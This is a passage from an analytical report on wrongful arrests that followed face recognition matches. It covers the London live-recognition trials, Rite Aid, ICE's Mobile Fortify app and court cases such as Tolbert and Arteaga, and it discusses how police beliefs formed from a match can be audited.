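| Green | Her plate and her type of car were different | Each officer left the check to another |

The contrary evidence went unused for different reasons. The officer in Killinger's case saw it and explained it away, while the officer in Dillon's case allegedly withheld it. Osorio had an alibi, but the detective would have had to look for it. A rule that officers must tell judges about contrary evidence might have helped Dillon, but it would not have helped Osorio unless it also required the detective to investigate. The reasons also affect how much blame the officers deserve, since withholding evidence from a judge is worse than failing to find it.

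### How many cases are known

The ACLU of Georgia describes Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman arrested on a Maryland warrant, as the fourteenth person in the United States whose wrongful arrest followed an incorrect face recognition result. Her case became public in April 2026. By June, the ACLU's total was fifteen.

A count of fifteen wrongful arrests is already too low. Dillon's complaint names fourteen people, including Dillon himself, whose arrests it describes as wrongful. Adding Killinger and Osorio, whom it does not name, brings the total to at least sixteen. The complaint also discusses Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a fifty-dollar drug sale after a search with a low confidence score. Lynch maintained that the match was false but could not obtain enough information to challenge it. Whether to count him depends on how much proof of error is required.

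Totals published by different organisations can differ for similar reasons. A count of police searches would leave out Killinger, because a casino ran the software. A count might include or exclude the Florida father, because the software may have matched his face correctly. Any total also soon becomes out of date, because cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in June 2021, and her case took almost five years to become public. So a small number of known arrests from the past year is weak evidence that police have become more careful.

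The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. Many of these people could show that they were far away at the time of the crime. An innocent man like Cole, who lives near the shop and spent the afternoon alone, would find it much harder to prove the error, and might accept a plea bargain or go to prison without ever being counted.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the sixteen known wrongful arrests, either. According to the first version of Dillon's complaint, FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year. Dividing the known arrests by the number of searches would be misleading, because most searches don't lead to an arrest and nobody knows how many wrongful arrests remain undiscovered. Calculating the risk of arresting an innocent person would require knowing how many arrests followed a match and how many of those people were innocent.

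### Whether this is simply bad police work

Many people in policing would blame these cases on bad police work rather than bad technology. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, did so after Dillon sued. It said that results are never "matches", that officers must establish probable cause independently, and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely on the search alone. The officer also had the manager's choice from the line-up, so that last criticism isn't quite accurate, but the agency is right that a search result doesn't require anyone to make an arrest.

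The reply is convincing in several cases. An employer could have confirmed Osorio's alibi, and Killinger was carrying his licence. Department policies in Florence and Jacksonville Beach already described matches as leads. Detectives also arrested innocent people because of tips, sketches and mistaken witnesses long before they had face recognition. The detectives who failed to check a match might not have checked a tip either.

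But without the search, Dillon would almost certainly never have been a suspect in Jacksonville Beach. A tip usually comes from somebody who knows something about the suspect or the crime, whereas a face search can pick a person with no connection to the crime out of millions of photographs because he looks like the culprit. Dillon's arrest required both the false match and the failure to investigate it, so the technology still matters even if the officer is to blame.

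The resemblance also makes line-ups less reliable, though they are normally good police practice. In more than half of the ACLU's fifteen cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. Woodruff's case is the hardest of these to attribute to carelessness, because the victim identified her and a court found no proof that the officer lacked probable cause. Officers can therefore identify the wrong person while following their usual routine, although an officer who knew of this weakness could look for another kind of evidence.

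In its complaint, the ACLU says that investigators made essentially the same mistakes in every known case, and infers that the problem is systemic. The shared mistakes are unsurprising, because people aren't wrongfully arrested when police check the match and find the error. Suppose that police receive 1,000 false leads and reject 990 of them. They arrest the other ten people, and all ten cases show a failure to investigate, even though officers caught 99 percent of the errors. The same ten cases could also come from twenty false leads, of which officers caught half.

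The list of arrests would look the same whether police rarely accept false matches or accept them as often as they reject them. If they rarely do, the reply that bad police work is to blame would be largely right. If they accept them about half the time, it would make little sense to blame a few careless detectives. Researchers would need to count the false matches that police investigated and dropped to know which is true, and those cases seldom give anyone a reason to sue.

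## Systems observed in use

Lawsuits leave out the matches that officers rejected. Two University of Essex researchers saw both rejected and accepted matches when they observed the Metropolitan Police's trials of live face recognition on the public in London, which ran between 2016 and 2019.

In live face recognition, a camera scans people as they walk past, and software compares each face with a watchlist, a gallery of people the police are looking for. When a face scores above the threshold, the system alerts officers in a control room, often a parked van, who review the match. If they find it credible, they radio a description to colleagues on the street, who stop the person and check their identity.

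### Six trials in London

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six of the ten trials, held in Stratford, Soho and Romford. The system issued 46 alerts, and the analysis includes 42 of them. Officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. They lost four of the 26 people, usually in a crowd, and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the match was wrong for 14 of those people and right for eight.

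Officers did not reject a single alert until midway through the third trial:

| | First 7 alerts | Next 35 alerts | All 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The officers may have learned from their early mistakes, and the researchers noticed the officers' confidence growing. But the watchlists had also grown from a few hundred people to about 2,000, and the locations had changed, so experience may not explain all of the improvement.

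These figures partly answer the question that the lawsuits leave open. If every match that officers rejected was false, they caught 16 of at least 30 false matches, or at most 53 percent. The true share may be lower, because nobody checked the identities of the people in the rejected matches.

The missing checks also undermine a well-known figure. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81 percent inaccurate and that the police had attacked the findings. The 81 percent figure counts all 34 unconfirmed alerts as errors, although officers never established who 20 of those people were. Of the matches they did check, 64 percent were wrong.

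Officers were supposed to accept a match only if it was more likely than not to be right. But 36 percent of the people they stopped had been matched correctly, and the figure would have been 46 percent even if the four people they lost track of had all been correct matches. Either the officers were poor at telling similar faces apart, or they were applying a looser standard than the official one.

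A correct match could also leave officers with a false belief. In Romford, the software correctly recognized someone who was still on an out-of-date watchlist, although the courts had already dealt with the case. In Soho, by contrast, a false match led officers to stop the wrong person, who turned out to be wanted for something else. They made an arrest, although the match had given them no good reason for it.

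### A presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray conclude that officers tended to presume they should act on an alert. At the last Romford trial, when officers in the van disagreed about an alert, their policy was to stop the person. To gain time, they sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while they were still comparing the faces. Each time, those colleagues tried to stop the person, even when the officers in the van then decided that the match was wrong.

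At Romford, street officers also carried handheld devices that showed them the alerts directly. The police intended this as a further check, but street officers never rejected a match that staff in the van had accepted, and they often acted on matches that the staff had rejected or were still considering.

A second reviewer who can only turn a "no" into a "yes" makes false matches more likely to be accepted. Suppose two reviewers each accept 30 percent of false matches, and their errors are independent. If a stop requires both reviewers to accept the match, 9 percent of false matches lead to a stop (0.3 × 0.3), compared with 51 percent if either reviewer can order one alone (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

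At the last trial, street officers made the final decision at least five times. They were right twice and wrong three times. One of the people they wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. Staff in the van later judged the match not credible.

In a 2019 case about similar trials in South Wales, the High Court gave weight to the human check of each match. Kotsoglou and Oswald question how much protection this check offers when an officer on the street receives a finding and a request to act on it. The Romford officers' record suggests that it offers little.

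But the presumption also led officers to people they would otherwise have missed, who accounted for two of the eight correct matches. In Soho, one officer left the van to stop a man while his colleagues were concluding that the age difference probably ruled him out, and the match proved correct. In Romford, street officers correctly stopped someone whom officers in the van had rejected.

Stopping someone also doesn't require believing that he is the wanted person. If an identity check takes a minute and the suspect is dangerous, an officer could reasonably check a man who probably isn't the suspect. But the official standard for accepting a match was "more likely than not", so anyone who heard that reviewers had accepted one would have overestimated how likely it was to be correct.

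Working conditions also encouraged officers to act. In Stratford, the street team stood so close to the cameras that a matched person would walk past within seconds. At one trial there, bored control room staff became busy when the only alert in ten hours came in, and the alert led officers to stop the wrong woman. In Soho, an officer whose radio and tablet had both failed chased a man across Leicester Square. When officers later had time to compare the pictures, they saw that the two men had different eye colours and that only one had moles.

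Officers heard mixed messages in briefings about how far to trust the system. They were told never to treat an alert as proof of identity, but on the day of the first Stratford trial an officer also said the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Officers stopped four people that day, and all four were the wrong people.

### How police and software influenced each other

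Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, combine the London observations with a separate study of trials in South Wales. They argue that "assisted" describes the technology better than "automated", because police make choices at every stage, including whom to put on the watchlist, where to place the cameras and how high to set the threshold.

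Those choices limit what other officers notice. In ordinary street policing, an officer becomes suspicious after seeing somebody, whereas with live recognition the suspicion begins with an alert and the officer decides whether to share it. Since watchlists come largely from custody photographs, the system directs attention to people the police already know. Some officers also considered the offence listed beside the watchlist picture when they judged a match, much as criminal records swayed people in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

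In training, South Wales Police told operators to ignore the similarity scores and look at the pictures. Many operators read the scores aloud anyway, especially high ones. In London, police sometimes decided to stop someone partly because the score was high.

The London records suggest that high scores deserved some weight. The threshold was 0.55. In Soho and Romford, six of the eight correct matches scored 0.61 or more, while none of the nine people whom officers wrongly stopped there scored above 0.60. A threshold of 0.61 would therefore have removed all nine errors, but also two correct matches. This threshold was picked with the results already known, and 17 stops are too few to show that it would work as well again. Still, an operator who ignored the scores gave up useful information. In return, the operator's agreement adds more to the software's result when the scores are ignored,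 as it did in the laboratory when people judged faces without a label.

Operators could also lose trust in a system. One operator in South Wales grew frustrated and began to doubt whatever his system reported, because his van had produced no correct alerts all day while another team was making arrests. The lack of correct alerts gave him some reason for doubt, but it may also have been due to where his van was parked.

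### Why the error rates look so different

Current figures look far better than those from the trials. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and counted ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003 percent according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live recognition over the same period. Its later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts for "last year", probably because it covers different months.

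The 0.0003 percent is the share of scanned faces that produced a false alert. It shows an innocent passer-by how likely the system is to flag him, but not what an officer who receives an alert should believe. The officer needs to know what share of alerts are false. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, the two rates are:

- False alerts per face scanned: 10 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.0003 percent.
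- False alerts per alert: 10 ÷ (962 + 10) = about 1 percent.

The second figure is probably too high, because a correct alert doesn't always end in an arrest. The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes how officers stopped a man in May 2026 because of an alert about court restrictions, questioned him briefly and let him go.

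A pilot at London railway stations shows how much the two rates can differ. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but either side could cite these figures. One false alert in 330,000 faces is 0.0003 percent, the same rate as on the streets. Yet the only alert at the stations was wrong, while about one in a hundred alerts on the streets was. An officer who moved between the two operations could assume the software was equally accurate in both and badly misjudge how likely an alert was to be correct.

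The difference arises because the share of alerts that are false depends on how many wanted people walk past. In the invented gallery searches, it similarly depended on the chance that the culprit was in the gallery.

The dispute over the earlier trials had the same source. White and colleagues note that the police reported a false positive rate of 0.1 percent of everyone who passed the cameras, while the Essex figures implied a rate of about 80 percent of alerts. Both sides had real numbers, but only the Essex rate was limited to cases in which an officer had a decision to make.

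The error rate has probably fallen since 2019, because about 1 percent is far below the trials' rate on any reasonable count. Part of the evidence comes from an independent body, the National Physical Laboratory, which tested the technology with the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In 2023 it reported about one false alert per 6,000 faces for a watchlist of 10,000 people and a threshold of 0.6. At that rate, three million faces would produce about 500 false alerts. The police counted ten, most likely because they use a stricter threshold.

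Eight of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged were black. The police say the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. The likelihood of such an imbalance arising by chance depends on the proportion of passers-by who were black. If half were black, eight or more of the ten would be black about 5 percent of the time. If a fifth were, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

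### How often officers reject an alert

In the London trials, officers rejected 38 percent of alerts. South Wales officers rejected 97 percent at the 2017 Champions League final, judging 78 of the system's 2,632 alerts credible. They rejected about 70 percent at the other events in the South Wales study.

The higher rejection rate among Welsh officers could come from more careful review or from worse alerts. Many of the watchlist pictures for the football final were poor, and the software produced so many bad matches that officers had to reject most alerts. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how many rejections were correct, but White and colleagues complained in 2021 that tests of live systems had not reported operators' accuracy.

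Current practice is less well documented. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, and spoke briefly to the other six. Reviewers caught at most four of the ten false matches, because officers may have lost some of the people they did not stop. If these ten were a random sample of such errors, the true share that did not lead to a stop could be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

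If 99 alerts in 100 are correct, officers can reasonably accept nearly all of them. But officers who do so catch few errors, so the low number of wrongful stops must be due mainly to the software and its threshold. The laboratory finding that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare suggests that better software could make the officers' review even less effective.

Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the force's work on live recognition, told reporters that nobody had ever been arrested because of a false alert. The Soho arrest in 2018 followed a false alert, although officers made it for an unrelated offence. Officers probably prevent most arrests based on false alerts by talking to the person on the street. The software matches a passer-by to a particular named person, and an identity document or a fingerprint scan can usually show within minutes whether the match is correct.

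Cole has no such protection. His driving licence would show a detective that he is Cole, which nobody doubts, but no document he carries can show whether he is the man in the shop's footage. The Metropolitan Police's record of few wrongful arrests from live recognition is therefore weak evidence about searches that begin with an unknown face.

### Rite Aid's shop staff

People need a reason to check a match, even when they could do so quickly. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using live face recognition recklessly. Between 2012 and 2020, hundreds of its shops compared customers with a database of people the company suspected of theft or other misconduct. The software alerted employees to matches, and they might then follow the customer, search them, tell them to leave or call the police.

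The Commission alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Many of the database pictures were of poor quality because they came from security cameras or employees' phones. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and did not adequately warn employees that it could be wrong. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

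One picture in the database produced more than 900 alerts in five days, at more than 130 shops across the country. No thief could have visited them all, so anyone who saw the full list would have known most of the alerts were false. But an employee in Los Angeles saw only the alert on his own phone and could not tell that shops in New York were getting alerts from the same picture.

Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking how often matches were false or what employees did about them. A later version of the system let employees report bad matches, and company policy required them to, but according to the Commission, Rite Aid did not make sure they did. Without those reports, the company couldn't learn which pictures caused errors, and employees who had wrongly accused a customer might never have found out.

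Rite Aid settled the case and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, so no court tested the Commission's account. The company disputed the allegations and said it had piloted the technology in a limited number of shops and stopped using it more than three years earlier. Because of the missing records, nobody can say what share of Rite Aid's alerts were false or how many of them employees ignored.

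### Mobile Fortify and a person's papers

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph a person's face and search government photographs for a match. The app can return a name, a date of birth, a nationality and details of the person's immigration status. Officers can check someone more quickly than a shop employee can, because they can ask for documents. The dispute over the app is about what happens when the documents conflict with its match.

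In October 2025, the technology news site 404 Media published a statement by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. He said ICE officials had told the committee that they treated an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. By his account, an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as a foreigner.

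This is a serious claim from someone in a position to know, but it is a political opponent's summary of what officials said. It also describes only what officers may do, not how often they have set documents aside.

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, has defended the app as lawful and said it uses a deliberately high matching threshold. A high threshold does not determine what an officer should believe when a person produces good evidence that the match is wrong.

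Suppose that when the app reports that someone is a foreigner, it is correct 99 times in 100, so the odds are 99 to 1. Suppose also that half of the citizens it wrongly reports can show a birth certificate, while only one in 1,000 foreigners can show a convincing false or borrowed one. A birth certificate then multiplies the odds of citizenship by 500. The odds that the person is a foreigner fall to about 0.2 to 1, a probability of 17 percent. An officer who trusts the app and disregards the certificate would be wrong about five in six of the people who show one.

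These numbers are invented. A real officer has some reason for caution, because an American birth certificate has no photograph and could belong to somebody else. That justifies checking the certificate with the issuing office rather than disregarding it.

The app has also returned conflicting matches for the same person. In January 2026, 404 Media reported testimony from a border official about a woman in Oregon whom officers had scanned twice. The app returned two different names, both wrong. One case can't show how often this happens, but the conflicting results at least gave the officers a warning that a single scan would not have given.

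A correct face match wouldn't settle someone's immigration status. A person who became a citizen last year may still have an old photograph in an immigration file. The app could correctly match her face to that photograph and return an outdated status, much as the Romford system correctly recognized someone the police no longer wanted. Raising the similarity threshold wouldn't prevent this error, because both faces are hers. Her naturalisation certificate could correct the error, but only if the officer treats it as evidence.

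## Why beliefs formed from a match are hard to audit

The researchers in London watched officers accept or reject matches, so they could count how often each happened. Most investigations have no observer, so anyone who later asks why a detective believed a match has only the paperwork and the detective's own account.

### Testing the software and testing the belief

An audit of face recognition software measures how often the software is wrong. Testers run it on photographs of people whose identities they know and count the errors. If someone doubts the result, they can run the same version on the same photographs again.

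To audit a belief, an auditor has to establish what the person would have concluded without the match. Nobody can observe this for the detective in Cole's case, because he has already heard Cole's name.

Researchers can get around this by comparing groups. Suppose they give 200 detectives the same file and tell half of them that a face search matched the suspect. Of the 100 who hear about the match, 70 think he is guilty, compared with 40 of the other 100. If the match made nobody less suspicious, about 30 of the 70 would not think him guilty without it. But the researchers can't tell which 30, and all 70 may give the same reasons. A court judging one detective has no comparison group.

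Either the software or the detective's reasoning can pass an audit when the other fails. For example, the software may have an excellent record, but the detective may believe its result only because he misread a score as a probability.

### Why nobody can subtract the match afterwards

A detective who has seen Cole's photograph beside the frame can't compare the two again as if for the first time. Green had marked up the fingerprint before the search, so the Mayfield inquiry could show that his reading of it later changed. Face searches usually leave no record of how the investigator read the image before seeing a match.

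Striking the match from the file doesn't remove its effects either, because police gathered much of the later evidence as a result of it. Some of that evidence can still be useful. If the match leads officers to search Cole's flat and they find the stolen watch, the watch still counts against him, because a false match would not have put it there. The shop assistant's choice of his photograph is weaker evidence, because the assistant could easily have chosen it if the match were false and Cole only looked like the thief. An auditor therefore has to consider how likely each piece of evidence would have been if the match were wrong.

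The detective's own explanation may not show whether the match influenced what he saw, even if he is honest. People in the face-matching experiments were poor judges of their own accuracy. A detective who says he looked at both pictures and saw the same man may be describing a likeness he would have seen without the match, or one he saw because he expected it.

In 2017, Jeff Kukucka and colleagues published a survey of 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries. About seven in ten thought cognitive bias was a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, and about half thought so of their own field. Only about a quarter thought it influenced their own judgements.

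These answers could all be true if bias affected a quarter of examiners and all of those examiners knew it, but the experiments give little reason to think people notice their own bias. The survey covered forensic work in general rather than face searches. Still, it suggests that if an auditor asks reviewers whether a match swayed them, most will say no, including some whom it did sway.

### What the Washington Post found in police records

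In January 2025, three Washington Post reporters, Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer, published the largest attempt to check from records whether officers had corroborated their matches. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* summarizes their method. They identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of these shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. The other 23 included 15 departments, in 12 states, that had arrested suspects without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

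Fifteen of 23, or 65 percent, is a share of departments, so a department that arrested someone on a match alone once counts the same as one that did it every week. The figures therefore don't establish Biometric Update's broader statement that American police "regularly" make such arrests.

The missing records also leave a wide range of possibilities. The lowest share below assumes that no department with missing or thin records made such an arrest, and the highest assumes that they all did:

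| Departments | Number | Known to have made such an arrest | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave detailed records | 23 | 15 | 65% | 65% |
| Gave any records | 40 | 15 | 38% | 80% |
| Identified as users | 75 | 15 | 20% | 89% |

Neither extreme is likely, but the records can't narrow the range. They can also make officers look worse than they were, because a detective may check an alibi without writing it down. Departments that keep poor records escape the criticism that the 15 received, so a department could make its conduct look better by recording less.

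The reporters examined eight wrongful arrests more closely. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* that police failed to check alibis in six and to collect important evidence in five. In one case, they ignored DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else. Lazzaro adds that few departments keep records of their use of face recognition, and that the total number of people affected is impossible to know.

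### Wording that hides a search

Some police documents describe a match as far stronger than it was. Lazzaro reports that officers called uncorroborated results a "100% match" or wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified the culprit.

In a New Jersey murder case, an officer searched with an Instagram photograph and wrote that the search revealed "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026) describes two candidate lists of ten pictures that prosecutors later handed over. Miles was eighth on one, while five pictures of him filled the first five places on the other. Someone who read only "a positive match" could not tell which of these results the officer had seen.

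Other documents never mention the technology. Detective Kilmer, for example, swore that he had used "investigative tools" to find Osorio. Anyone who searched a department's files for "face recognition" would miss such a case.

### *State v. Tolbert* and the warrant that left out the search

On 14 February 2024, a street camera in Cleveland recorded a man shooting another man, who later died. The picture wasn't clear enough to identify the gunman. Detectives thought he had run towards a building at 403 East 152nd Street, so they watched the area on live cameras. On 20 February, they saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk leave the area and go to a shop.

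The detectives sent stills from the shop's camera to a regional police intelligence centre, the Fusion Center, which searched with Clearview AI, a product that compares faces with pictures from the internet. The search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). In its email, the centre called him a "likely match".

Detective Michael Legg applied for a search warrant the same day. In the application, quoted in the appeal court opinion *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), he wrote that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification" of the suspect, who was on parole at Apartment 1 in that building. Legg did not mention face recognition, the photographs of other people or the centre's warning that results are only leads. A judge signed the warrant. Officers found a pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit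 in the apartment, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder.

The police believed that the man in the shop was the gunman, and also that he was Tolbert. The software compared only the shop stills, so its match was evidence only for the second belief. The first rested on the detectives' comparison of build, clothes and walk. They made that comparison before the search, so the match can't have caused it. This is a rare case in which an auditor can answer part of the question from the order of events.

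The parole address, if correct, is also good evidence that the man in the shop was Tolbert. Detectives looked it up because of the match, but a stranger the software had wrongly picked from the internet would be very unlikely to have lived in the building they were already watching. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports Tolbert, argues that the warrant application contained no independent confirmation. That claim seems too strong unless the address was wrong. Tolbert's lawyers dispute the address, saying a state police database did not list that apartment.

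Even a correct address wouldn't show that the man in the shop was the gunman. Tolbert's lawyers argued that video from the night of the shooting shows the suspect entering and leaving a different building, number 363, and that Legg left this out.

Legg testified that detectives also compared the shop stills with other pictures of Tolbert to verify the result. By then they knew whose pictures they were looking at. The comparison could have revealed an obvious difference, but it couldn't show what they would have thought without the match.

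### Where the Tolbert appeals stand

In January 2025, the trial judge excluded the evidence from the apartment. He compared the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant and called its information "admittedly unreliable". Prosecutors asked an appeals court to make him state his findings, but it refused in February, according to Mealey's *Court Won’t Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (2025).

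Prosecutors also appealed against the exclusion itself. On 25 September 2025, the Eighth District Court of Appeals reversed the order and sent the case back. Judge Calabrese wrote that the trial judge had not decided whether Legg knowingly or recklessly made false statements, or whether the rest of his application was enough to justify the search. The court did not rule that the warrant was valid.

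The trial court then excluded the evidence again, and prosecutors appealed a second time. The ACLU and other groups filed their brief in that appeal on 27 April 2026. In June, Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) reported that defence lawyers thought the case could force police to disclose their searches more clearly. The appeals court does not appear to have published a decision in the second appeal.

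The courts can strike the misleading words from Legg's application and ask whether the rest justified a search, but nobody can do the same with a detective's memory. If they strike the whole paragraph, they also remove the parole address, and what remains connects the unnamed suspect only with a building of several apartments. Prosecutors reply that the front door the suspect used leads only to Apartment 1, but Legg's application didn't mention that. It appears in a supplementary police report dated the day after the warrant.

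Under an earlier Ohio ruling, a court can instead add the facts an officer left out if he was merely negligent in presenting an inference as a fact. The paragraph would then describe a face search that returned photographs of several people, one of them on parole at Apartment 1, which might well be enough for a warrant. If Legg acted intentionally or with conscious indifference, the court must reject the warrant without adding those facts. The outcome may therefore depend on what Legg thought when he wrote "identification", the kind of belief that is hardest to audit.

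### What the defence may see

In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. Detectives sent a still from a nearby camera to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to search again with a better picture. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York police, where a detective chose a different still and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

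Two women from the shop then picked Arteaga's photograph from separate sets of six. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), one hesitated for more than two minutes. Neither recorded her confidence in her own words. A detective asked each woman whether she was one hundred percent sure, and each agreed. An auditor who found "one hundred percent" in the file could not tell how sure each woman had been before the detective suggested the figure.

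Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items about the search, including the software's name, source code and error rates, the original and edited probe images, the candidate list, and the analyst's notes and training. Prosecutors supplied the search report, with the leading candidates and their scores, and a few handwritten notes. Some probes had two sets of candidates, so the analyst had used either more than one database or more than one program, but it was unclear from these records which.

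The trial judge refused the rest. She reasoned that the search had produced only an additional photograph, and that police had arrested Arteaga on the basis of the women's identifications. Those were the stated grounds, but the women saw his photograph because of the search. If the software had picked an innocent lookalike, they might have identified that man instead. An audit that listed only the stated grounds for arrest would also miss the search's influence, and the case would look well corroborated.

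In June 2023, the appeal judges reversed her decision and ordered prosecutors to provide the remaining items. Route Fifty headlined its 2024 article on what followed *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency*.

New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed the ruling in June 2026, holding in the Miles case that defendants are not automatically entitled to all thirteen items. Prosecutors must identify the tools they used and explain how they used them, which Justice Fasciale called the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. They must disclose the software's name and maker, the original probe image and public information about the software's error rates, according to Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026). Defendants may still get the source code if they show a particular need for it. Reason adds that Maryland, Montana and Washington require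 police to tell defendants about a facial recognition search before trial.

Prosecutors in the Miles case also argued that the search was irrelevant because an informant would have led police to him anyway. The file offers some support for this claim. The informant had already given police the man's nickname, his Instagram account, and his former girlfriend's name and address. The former girlfriend later identified Miles from video stills, so officers could probably have learned his name without software. But the informant also identified Miles from an arrest photograph, and the police report dates that identification only as "later on", after the search. No witness identified him as the gunman, so the prosecutors' argument concerns only how police learned his name.

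A right to see records helps only if the records exist. In the same case, the state police had no record of any search request, and the source of the two candidate lists remains unclear. In a Minnesota burglary case, an analyst looked through 20 booking photographs, ruled out several people and proposed Gerald Archambault. She didn't keep the results, so nobody can now check whether another of the 20 was a better match. A judge excluded the face recognition evidence in September 2024 but let the case continue because a separate tip had also named Archambault.

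### Errors that escape every count

A false match becomes a known error only if someone discovers that a search took place, shows that it picked the wrong person and makes this public. Many defendants never learn about the search. An October 2024 Washington Post investigation, cited by the ACLU, drew on records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software.

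A guilty plea usually prevents the remaining steps. An innocent person may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence or to get out of jail sooner. The defense then can't challenge the match at trial, and the defense lawyer has little reason to keep asking for the candidate list. The plea also makes the match look correct, so police may count the error as a success.

Suppose 100 matches lead to arrests, and ten of those matches are false. Six of the ten people plead guilty. Prosecutors drop the charges against three for lack of evidence, and none of the three learns about the search. One proves that the match was wrong. A department that counts only proven errors will report one false match instead of ten, and it will have recorded six of the nine it missed as solved crimes.

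Counting dropped charges wouldn't fix this, because prosecutors sometimes drop charges against guilty people too. People whom police investigate and then leave alone are missing from both counts, and may never know that software flagged them.

More errors probably go undetected in minor cases than in serious ones. The penalties are lower, so a defendant has less to gain from a long legal fight, and DNA that could clear him is less likely to exist. News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* reports that one county ran 975 searches for 158 police agencies in nearly six months, mostly for theft and fraud. Officials refused to name the agencies. A suburb of 15,000 people ran 1,377 searches in 2025, sometimes several for one case.

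### The minimum record

Arteaga's thirteen items would go a long way towards an audit of the software. Eleven concern the software, the pictures or the databases, and two concern the analyst. None concerns what the detectives knew or believed before the search, so an audit of their beliefs needs a different record, and someone has to make part of it before the match arrives:

| What to log | What an auditor could learn from it |
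|---|---|
| The investigator's suspects and reasons, with a time, before the search | What changed after the match |
| Every search, including those that found nobody, with the original and edited probe images, gallery, software version and threshold | Whether a rerun gives the same result, and how many attempts police made |
| The full candidate list, with ranks and scores | Who else the software proposed, and how close the scores were |
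| The reviewer's decision on each candidate, the reasons, and whether the ranks, scores or criminal records were visible | How much the reviewer's agreement adds to the software's result |
| The exact message to the investigator, and who else heard about the match and when | Which later judgements the match could have influenced |
| Each later check, including those that found nothing or pointed to somebody else | Whether contrary evidence existed and what officers did with it |
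| How the case ended, and what evidence apart from the match confirmed or refuted it | Whether a plea is hiding an unconfirmed match |

Unsuccessful searches belong in the log because each attempt is another chance of error. Suppose that when the culprit isn't in the gallery, a search leads a reviewer to accept a stranger as a match 10 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one error is 19 percent after two searches and 41 percent after five. An auditor who saw only the last search in the file would put the risk at 10 percent.

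With this record, an auditor could give a second detective only the evidence that the match could not have influenced and ask how strong the case against the suspect is. The answer would help estimate what a detective might have concluded without the match, but it would not prove what the first detective would have concluded. By repeating this over many cases, the auditor could measure how often the match made a difference. In Cole's case, the second detective would receive a blurred frame and the shop assistant's original description of the thief, and would have no reason to name Cole.

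## Whether safeguards keep human judgement independent

An auditor can learn from a log that a match influenced a detective, but by then the detective may have made an arrest. Police forces and lawmakers also have safeguards that apply earlier, some limiting what people may do with a match and others limiting what they know when they judge it.

### The rule that a match is only a lead

The best-known safeguard bars officers from arresting someone on a match alone. If a reviewer accepts a false match, the rule is meant to stop that error from leading straight to an arrest.

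The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's *Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2023) contains a typical safeguard. Under this policy, a search result is not a positive identification and does not establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant, but "merely serves as an investigative lead". The investigator "must establish, through other corroborating evidence", that the person found is the culprit. Kentucky's departments don't have to adopt this text, but state law requires them to have some policy before they use face recognition.

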